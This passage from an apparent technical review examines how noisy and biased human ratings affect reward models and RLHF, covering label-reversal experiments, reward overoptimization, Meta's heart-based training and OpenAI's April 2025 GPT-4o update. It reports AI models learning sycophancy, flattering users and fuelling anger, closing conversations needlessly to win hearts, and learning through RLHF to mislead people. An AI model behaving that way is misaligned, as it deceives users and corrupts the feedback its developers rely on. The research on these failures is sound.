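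On average, participants went against their own usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The top of that range happens to match the noise rate of about 0.2 estimated from the chatbot retest, although the tasks have little in common.

A smaller study of the same kind gives evidence against inattention. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 52 people in the main analysis. Participants made their usual choice more than 99 percent of the time for three easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent of the time for three controversial ones. On the controversial pairs, their unusual choices took an average of 11 to 14 seconds, compared with 9 to 10 for their usual ones. Careless choices would probably have been faster. Participants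 could also take back each choice before it counted, but they did so less than 2 percent of the time, so few of the changes were slips they noticed.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some participants relied more and more on the factor they considered most important. Others kept shifting the weight they gave to different factors.

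Part of this apparent shift is estimation error, since 60 choices give only a rough picture of someone's priorities. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this error by simulating people who always followed the same rules. Models fitted to different sessions of one simulated person agreed on 88 to 89 percent of possible pairs. Models fitted to different sessions of one real person agreed on 80 to 81 percent, and models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 percent. Real people therefore varied more than estimation error would explain, but random choices could account for some of the difference.

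Participants whose choices were unstable were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants' choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose choices and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices. Random choices would produce some gap on their own, because no model can predict them. The growth of errors over time is better evidence of real change. Errors for the least stable group tended to increase as the predicted choices got further from the training session, a trend that was clear in three of four analyses. Random error alone would not get harder to predict over time.

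Even when a person's opinion has really changed, a developer may not be right to follow the change. A participant who considers fewer factors by the fourth session may have worked out what matters, which would make the later choices the better guide, or may just be tired, which would favor the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The same applies to the user who rated the tax explanation 50 and then 100, although opinions about a tax explanation may be more or less stable than opinions about who should receive a kidney.

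### Objections and the random-utility reply

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that most inconsistency is not just inattention, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. The slow, changeable choices about kidney patients support their argument, but the scores of exactly 50 in PRISM suggest that inattention still matters in some data.

Ghafouri and colleagues also address the objection that errors average out in large datasets. They argue that errors caused by wording or context may not, which is correct whenever everyone sees the same wording. They answer the complaint that checking is expensive by arguing that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They accept that nobody knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models.

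The most serious objection is that existing statistical models can already handle inconsistency. Economists use random-utility models, in which the value a person places on an option has a stable part and a part that varies between occasions. Under these models, someone who chooses answer A over answer B 75 percent of the time has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model can measure its strength. The kidney studies fit this account well, since people changed their choices most often when the two patients were close in priority. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who is indifferent may choose differently each time while following a stable rule.

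Ghafouri and colleagues accept this account for constructed preferences, but argue that it doesn't distinguish these preferences from non-attitudes, or from choices that depend on irrelevant features such as wording and order.

Non-attitudes do less harm in pairwise choices than in ratings. If people with no opinion choose at random, they pick each answer half the time, and the Bradley–Terry model correctly estimates a gap of zero. But the three ratings of the greeting average 53, which would train a reward model to score a perfectly good reply as mediocre.

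A rater with no opinion may still favor an answer because of an irrelevant feature, such as its position. Suppose such a rater picks whichever answer comes first 75 percent of the time. If answer A always comes first, the rater will choose it 75 percent of the time without preferring it. Randomizing the order brings the figure to 50 percent. A developer can't randomize an answer's length in the same way, so a habit of picking the longer answer will still look like a preference for its content.

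The random-utility reply also assumes that developers can observe how often one person chooses A, but most datasets contain only one choice per person for each pair. If 75 of 100 people choose A, each person may have a 75 percent chance of choosing A, or 75 people may always choose A and 25 always choose B. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because people would repeat their choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of the time in the first case and every time in the second. A developer can reasonably train one model to favour A slightly in the first case, but in the second that model would regularly disappoint a quarter of its users.

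## What errors in ratings do to the trained model

A developer usually can't tell which recorded choices were mistakes, so the mistakes stay in the training data. Random mistakes mainly weaken what the reward model learns, but mistakes that favour one kind of answer teach it a wrong preference, and extra data reinforce that preference.

### Random reversals

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and each recorded choice has a 20 percent chance of being the reverse of what the rater prefers. This noise rate (ε) matches the rough estimate from the chatbot retest. A then gets 64 percent of the choices from people who prefer it (0.8 × 0.8) and another 4 percent from people who prefer B (0.2 × 0.2), or 68 percent in total. If p is the true preference probability,

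observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The true gap here is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, but the reward model learns log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. The better answer still scores higher, in this pair and every other, as long as ε is below 0.5. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that DPO learns the same distorted probabilities.

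The gaps don't all shrink by the same proportion:

| Raters who prefer A | Recorded choices for A | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If a fifth of choices are reversed, no answer can be chosen over another more than 80 percent of the time, so the gap between their learned scores can't exceed 1.39. When 99 percent of raters reject an answer because its medical advice is dangerous, the reversals shrink the gap by about 70 percent, while they shrink the gap for a small difference in style by about 40 percent. The reward model therefore still scores the dangerous answer lower, but by too little.

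If the gaps between rewards shrink by half, the penalty for drifting from the starting model during reinforcement learning counts twice as much relative to the rewards. The developer can lower the penalty to compensate, but this doesn't restore the lost distinction between large and small gaps.

Random reversals also raise the amount of data needed. Among 100 accurate choices, A would get about 80, which is 30 more than an even split. Chance typically moves an even split by 5, so A's lead is six times the chance variation. If 20% of the choices are reversed, A gets about 68, and its lead of 18 is only 3.6 times the chance variation. The lead grows in proportion to the number of choices, but chance variation grows only with the square root, so restoring the ratio to six takes (6 / 3.6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many choices. In general, the factor is 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. It is about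 1.6 at a noise rate of 0.1, 6 at 0.3, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45. At 0.5, no amount of data is enough, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that losses corrected for noise also fail there, because they divide by 1 − 2ε.

These calculations assume that the reward model averages over many choices. In practice, a single reversed choice can strongly influence the model, because training adjusts it most in response to unexpected choices.

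### How training selects overrated answers

Noisy labels cause a reward model to overrate some answers and underrate others. Even if these errors average to zero, they still affect the trained model, because training pushes it toward the answers with the highest scores, and those tend to be overrated.

Suppose ten answers to a tax question all deserve a 3 out of 5, and the reward model's estimates have a typical error of 0.5. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated how much the highest estimate among several equally good options exceeds the true value on average. The excess is 0.56 times the typical error with two options, 1.03 times with four and 1.54 times with ten. The top-scoring tax answer would therefore get an estimate of almost 3.8 on average, although it deserves a 3.

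The chosen option also tends to be overestimated when the options differ in quality. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.

Choosing among equally good answers does no harm beyond giving a false impression of progress. Quality suffers when a worse answer is chosen because its score is too high. If one of the ten tax answers deserves a 3.5 and the other nine deserve a 3, the reward model gives the better answer the highest score only about a third of the time.

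How much of the winner's apparent lead is real depends on the reliability of the scores, in the same sense as the ICC. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula for the rest:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × spread of scores × expected lead of the winner

If the scores of ten answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score is 1.54 points above the average. Half of that difference, or 0.77 points, is error when reliability is 0.5, compared with 0.15 points when reliability is 0.9.

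An error that changes every answer's score by the same amount does no harm, because it doesn't affect which answer wins. But if a reward model adds a point only to long answers, they win more often. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), whenever a decision is between options with different biases, the winner is selected partly for its bias.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it can move the language model towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's accuracy is unknown. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model predicts past data almost perfectly but recommends a worthless option. A reward model that predicts held-out choices well may therefore still give its highest scores to bad answers.

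*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect with two reward models. A "gold" model stood in for human judgment, and a "proxy" model learned from the gold model's choices. As training raised the proxy score further and further, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Reversed labels can produce a similar illusion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 human choices released by Anthropic, and trained reward models on them. Wu used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then evaluated the selected answers with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected answers improved on a random answer. With half the labels reversed, they didn't improve at all, but the reward model's own scores for them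 still rose as the number of available answers increased.

More comparisons reduce these errors, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Some labels always favoured the better answer, while others followed Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the worse answer sometimes won. In both cases, the gold score improved with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, each further gain of the same size takes many times more data than the last.

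### Experiments with deliberate reversals

An early controlled study of how noise affects the language model itself comes from Google. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a model with 770 million parameters, T5-Large, to summarize Reddit posts and to answer as an assistant. A larger reward model defined which of two answers was better, so the researchers knew the correct choice for every pair. They then added errors in one of three ways:

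- **Random noise** reversed every choice with the same probability.
- **Stochastic noise** made reversals more likely when the two answers had similar scores, following the Bradley–Terry formula.
- **Gaussian noise** added a random error to each answer's score before comparing them, as an imperfect reward model would.

Gao and colleagues trained the language model on these choices with DPO and measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the starting model according to the larger reward model. Below a noise rate of 0.3, a 10-percentage-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 0.4, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half the time at a noise rate of 0.45, but less than half at 0.5. The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same rate.

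The formula for the amount of data helps explain this pattern. Raising the noise rate from 0 to 0.1 reduces the information in a dataset to about two thirds of what it was, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 reduces it to a quarter. At a noise rate of 0.45, 100,000 choices contain about as much information as 1,000 accurate ones, which may still be enough to learn something useful.

Later experiments used newer models. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reversed up to 30 percent of labels at random before DPO training and measured win rates on school mathematics problems. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced some of the graded preferences in HelpSteer2 with random ones and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A random label on their seven-point scale names the wrong winner three times in seven, so replacing 25, 50 or 75 percent of labels reverses about 11, 21 or 32 percent of them. This makes the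 two studies roughly comparable:

| Result | No added noise | About 10% reversed | About 20% reversed | About 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate after DPO, *TUR-DPO* | 58.7% | 56.2% | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| RewardBench accuracy, Afsharrad and colleagues | 84.3% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, Afsharrad and colleagues | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.9% | 59.7% |

The win rate in *TUR-DPO* drops sharply between 10 and 20 percent reversed labels, earlier than in the 2024 study. The tasks and models differ, and the initial error rates may differ too. Gao and colleagues began with choices that were correct by definition, but most preference data already contain errors before any labels are reversed. If 20 percent of labels are already wrong and an experimenter reverses a random 10 percent of all labels, 26 percent end up wrong.

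Afsharrad and colleagues also tried a milder error, moving labels one step up or down the scale, for example from "better" to "slightly better". This can create or remove a tie, but it never reverses a preference. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6 percent when they moved every label, about the same as without noise, but 80.8 percent when they moved three quarters of the labels. Moving fewer labels is unlikely to do more damage, so accuracy probably varies by a few points from one training run to the next, and the drop to 80.4 percent in the table could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the larger drops.

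A developer might not notice noisy labels, because a reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher and can remain stable while the gaps between scores shrink. When Wu reversed 10 percent of the labels, a reward model with 86 million parameters lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at picking the preferred answer. But the average gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers fell by half once about 16 percent of labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33 percent. The formula for reversals predicts that the gap for close pairs will halve at 25 percent.

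Random errors in the labels can also produce systematic errors in the reward model. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them reversed. A likely reason is that length is easy to detect, so the model can still learn to use it when the labels are too noisy for it to learn anything subtler. Similarly, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format.

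In these experiments, small amounts of random noise did limited damage, the damage grew with the noise rate, and nothing useful remained when labels were entirely random. Serious losses began at different noise rates in different experiments, so a developer can't take 0.3 as a safe limit.

### Errors that people really made

Simulated errors are convenient because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. With recorded errors, someone has to find them first.

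*RLTHF* (2025) checked preference data with a reward model trained on the original human choices. The model's rankings differed from 25 percent of the choices in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in a set of Reddit summaries. Reversing all the disputed labels before DPO improved the result overall, which suggests that more of them were wrong than right. But it doesn't show that they were all errors. Some may have been minority opinions, and a dataset that matches a reward model's rankings is also easier to learn from.

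Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made a cleaner comparison on a task where answers can be checked. They took 600 questions that people had translated into database queries and corrected the 372 translations that contained errors. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected set. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower with the original set, even though the models were large and recent.

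Zhu and Kang also explain why some earlier studies found that models could learn well from wrong answers. In one widely used set of supposedly incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, at least 16 percent were correct. Once Zhu and Kang removed these, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong solutions grew, with a measurable loss even at low rates. Errors also harmed the model in the preference experiments, but a reversed choice differs from a wrong solution because other raters' choices on similar pairs can outweigh it. If an answer key is wrong, a correct answer earns no reward.

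The wrong solutions came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so the model was already likely to produce them. It earned 149 percent more reward on this set than on the correct one and explored fewer alternatives. Errors that a model already tends to make are therefore easily rewarded and difficult to remove through training.

People may not notice when their choice is recorded wrongly. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91 percent of these cases, and many gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer. A developer who asks raters to confirm their choices may therefore miss most reversals. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that changed the preferred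 answer in nearly half of all examples. It went unnoticed for months after release.

### Errors that more data do not remove

Random reversals move every result towards an even split without changing the winner, but systematic errors can change it. Suppose raters compare a cautious, correct answer about a tax rule with a confident one that contains a wrong figure. If they judged on content alone, 38 percent would choose the confident answer, which corresponds to a score 0.5 below the cautious answer's. If the confident tone adds 1 to that score, the confident answer leads by 0.5 and 62 percent of raters choose it.

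With 100 choices, the developer can estimate the confident answer's share at roughly 53 to 72 percent. With 10,000, the range narrows to 61 to 63 percent but doesn't move any closer to 38. Random reversals at a rate of 0.2 would raise the confident answer's share from 38 percent to 43, so raters would still choose the correct answer more often.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence of this effect. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and had crowd workers mark factual errors in the answers. The instructions asked workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing factual errors, leaving out refusals:

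| Requested tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are less certain, because the percentages imply that they checked only 48 cautious and 57 assertive answers. The difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the central finding depends only on crowd workers missing far more of the errors in assertive answers, not on those answers containing more errors.

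More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more confident. In a related experiment, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal did. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour confident answers and to penalise factual errors only lightly.

It is less clear whether training on human feedback had already made models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

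Later work supports the broader concern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. Wu cites one study in which language models learned through RLHF to mislead people, and another in which RLHF amplified raters' bias towards agreement, which also happens with users' own scores. However, these results concern fluency, persuasion and agreement rather than assertiveness specifically, so they are no substitute for repeating the assertiveness experiment with current models.

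Hiring different raters can change the errors in the ratings. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts who had judged the same answers. Both groups ranked the models in the same order, but they often disagreed about individual items. A company that checks only the ranking would miss these disagreements, but a reward model learns from the individual items. AI judges didn't solve the problem, since all three that the study tested agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

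Adding poor-quality data can make a model worse. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators on a mixture of choices made by humans and by other models. With ordinary DPO, image quality peaked at 8,800 machine-labelled pairs and then declined as the researchers added more.

### Close pairs and weak preferences

People reverse their choices most often when the two options are close, as the kidney studies showed. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) adds that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some reversals reflect weak preferences, which the reward model should learn.

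Treating them as errors exaggerates the preference. Suppose a developer believes that 20 percent of choices are reversed and solves the formula from the start of this section for p:

p = (observed probability − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If a developer corrects for an assumed 20 percent of choices being reversed, an observed preference of 60 percent becomes 67 percent, and the implied reward gap between the two outputs rises from 0.41 to 0.69. An observed 80 percent becomes 100 percent, which implies an infinite gap. The correction is right if the choices really were reversed, but if they reflected weak preferences, the developer has turned a moderate advantage into certainty.

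*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) separates the two possibilities by modelling a choice in two steps. A person first chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, which already allows for weak preferences. Something external may then reverse the choice, with a probability that depends on the content and on how the two answers compare. But a single recorded choice doesn't show which step produced a surprising result.

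Wrong labels are hardest to find when the two answers are close in quality. Liang and colleagues calculated how accurate a partly trained model must be before a wrong label reliably has a higher DPO loss than a correct one. If 30 percent of labels are reversed and the better answer in each pair would win 60 percent of the time, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. If the better answer would win 95 percent of the time, they need only be within 18 points. A filter that deletes labels with a high loss will therefore tend to catch obvious mistakes but misjudge many close pairs.

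Researchers disagree about how much harm reversed preference labels do in close pairs. Gao and colleagues found that concentrating errors in close pairs made no significant difference when the overall error rate stayed the same. Wu found a large difference. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps made Wu's smaller reward model change its preferred answer in 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent for reversing the pairs with the largest gaps.

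Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the reward model the opposite of what people preferred. Raters who can't tell two answers apart choose at random, so they reverse only about half of the labels. Wu's result shows that reward models depend heavily on close pairs, but it probably overstates the harm from raters guessing on them.

Whether a developer should treat an unusual choice as an error depends on its cause. Software bugs and careless clicks produce real errors, and developers can estimate how common careless clicks are by including pairs in which one answer is obviously broken. Treating unusual choices as errors is misleading when raters have weak preferences or different tastes, and risky when most raters share a systematic error. If nine raters accept a confidently stated but wrong tax figure and the tenth looks it up and rejects it, a filter based on agreement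 will delete the only correct judgment and make the remaining labels look more reliable.

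## Feedback from users of deployed chatbots

A developer who pays annotators chooses which answers they judge and gets a score for each one. Users of a deployed chatbot can ignore the rating buttons, and most do, so the developer has to guess what the rest thought from the few who rate an answer.

### Who presses the button

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down. A low response rate does little harm by itself. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer, 80 percent of them are satisfied, and a random 1 percent respond. The developer gets about 80 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Chance typically moves the share of thumbs up by 4 percentage points, and more readers would shrink that error. The trouble starts when satisfied and dissatisfied people respond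 at different rates:

| Who responds | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of everyone | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 1% of satisfied users, 3% of dissatisfied users | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| 3% of satisfied users, 1% of dissatisfied users | 240 | 20 | 92% |

Users are equally satisfied in all three rows. A million readers would produce the same shares as 10,000, so this is a systematic error. The general rule is

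observed odds of a thumbs up = true odds × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

In the second row, the true odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio of response rates is 1/3. Multiplying them gives odds of 1.33 to 1, or 57 percent.

If dissatisfied users were always three times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, the developer could still tell which of two models people liked better. Raising satisfaction from 80 to 85 percent would raise the share of thumbs up from 57 to 65 percent. But the ratio probably depends on what people are doing. Someone who gets a correct tax rule may leave at once, while someone enjoying a friendly chat may stay and rate it. Suppose 90 percent of people asking about tax are satisfied, and 0.5 percent of the satisfied users and 3 percent of the others leave a rating. Then 60 percent of their ratings are thumbs up. If only 70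 percent of the people chatting are satisfied, but 3 percent of the satisfied users and 1 percent of the others leave a rating, 88 percent of their ratings are thumbs up. A reward model trained on both groups' ratings could learn to score a chatty style higher, even in answers about tax.

Users also apply their own definitions of a good answer. A thumbs up may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that the chatbot complied with a request it should have refused. A developer can stop hiring an annotator who rates carelessly or in bad faith, but has much less control over users.

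### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to attach a heart, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* what happened when Meta trained a model to earn these hearts. They call hearts implicit feedback, although a heart is a deliberate rating with only one possible value.

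Hearts were preferred to thumbs partly because they were more strongly associated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For the same increase in thumbs up, the odds were 5 percent higher, and for thumbs down they were 7 percent lower. These are only correlations, since people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

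Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million messages to predict hearts. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent, a hundred times the real rate, to give the model enough examples. They labeled every other message 0, although most people who like a message never add a heart. On later conversations, the reward model scored a message with a heart above one without 85 percent of the time.

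The reward model did even better at comparing whole chatbots. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of Meta's model and averaged the reward model's scores for their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version. With only ten versions, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the score a useful forecast.

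They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Reward models trained on annotators' choices also scored all three versions for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
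|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The three versions received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts. Compared with the first version, the increase was about 1 to 19 percent for the second and 19 to 37 percent for the third (95 percent intervals). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can leave many hearts.

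Hearts can increase without more people being satisfied. If 80 percent of messages satisfied users before, greater satisfaction alone could not explain a 28 percent increase, because if satisfied users kept giving hearts at the same rate, 102 percent of messages would have to satisfy them. At least part of the increase would have to come from messages of the kind that attract hearts. Consistent with this, the model's answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

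The model also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The version that put more weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said goodbye each time.

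Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent, but percentages mean little on a scale without a fixed zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the answer from the version without the heart reward about 52 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56 percent. The smaller weight therefore reduced helpfulness only slightly, although safety violations rose by about as much as with the larger one.

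The reward model trained on users' hearts was also bad at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It sometimes penalized justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias. Han and colleagues left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

The format of the data seems to have mattered less. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues kept only one answer from each pair in a public dataset of pairwise choices and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3 percent less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from people who had judged every pair, while real users choose when to respond, which makes their heart reactions hard to interpret. The experiment did not test the effect of that choice.

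### The GPT-4o update

Meta could trace the extra farewells to the heart reward because its three versions differed only in that reward. The cause is less certain in a better-known case, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

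OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases,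 but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so readers can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the April update apparently gave this feedback a larger role rather than introducing it.

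Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and had no release test for it. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting the users over the testers.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard against excessive agreeableness in particular. If people give more thumbs up to agreeable answers, they will do so in both the training data and the trial, so a model that has become too agreeable will look like a success. The testers had a chance of noticing because they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles instead.

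OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' reactions are good. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain the change. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a longer-term measure than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but people can also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

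PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, reports OpenAI's own measurements of a drop in sycophancy with GPT-5, the model that followed GPT-4o. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. GPT-5 also had many other changes, so these figures don't show how much the new approach to feedback contributed.

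Other developers have published even less about the role of users' ratings. In its 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic doesn't say how much weight responses from its feedback buttons carry in training.

### PRISM participants return after two years

Like chatbot users, PRISM's participants rated answers to their own prompts without a guideline. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues used those ratings to train new models and invited the participants back to try them. About a third, 530 people, returned.

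Participants compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as Meta released it. The second was the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third also learned a short numerical code for each participant to adapt to individual tastes. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant.

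| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly payment, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both models trained on the old ratings beat the original, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. Most of the gain came from training on everyone's ratings, since the personal code added only about 1.5 points. People's views of what they wanted had changed little since 2023. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of a good chatbot from that year, 92 percent agreed that these still applied, though seeing the old text may have encouraged them to agree.

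Part of the preference was for longer answers. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. With length held constant, the model with personal codes still had a clear advantage, but the other trained model's advantage shrank considerably.

Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The models with the extra training scored 0.46 points higher than the two without it on specificity, 0.50 higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool). With length held constant, each extra point on a trait went with an increase in participants' ratings of 4.9 points for specificity, 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

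Multiplying the increases by these effects gives a rough estimate of what each trait contributed. Specificity, an improvement few people would object to, accounts for about 2.2 points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. The training also rewarded sycophancy and relationship-seeking because participants gave one overall score.

The effect can also build up during a conversation. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the participant tended to be slightly more sycophantic in the next, and the link from participant to model was stronger. The experiment lasted less than an hour on average, so it can't show whether people benefit from such a model over months.

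The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, especially if that person is a user. The PRISM results and the GPT-4o case fit this idea. Testing it would require a second group who rated answers to other people's prompts, which PRISM-X didn't have.

Kirk and colleagues also measured participants' self-consistency. In 68.8 percent of cases, the ranking derived from a participant's slider ratings had the same favourite as the ranking they stated directly, compared with 25 percent for random picks. The average Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.57, so roughly 78 percent of pairs were in the same order in both.

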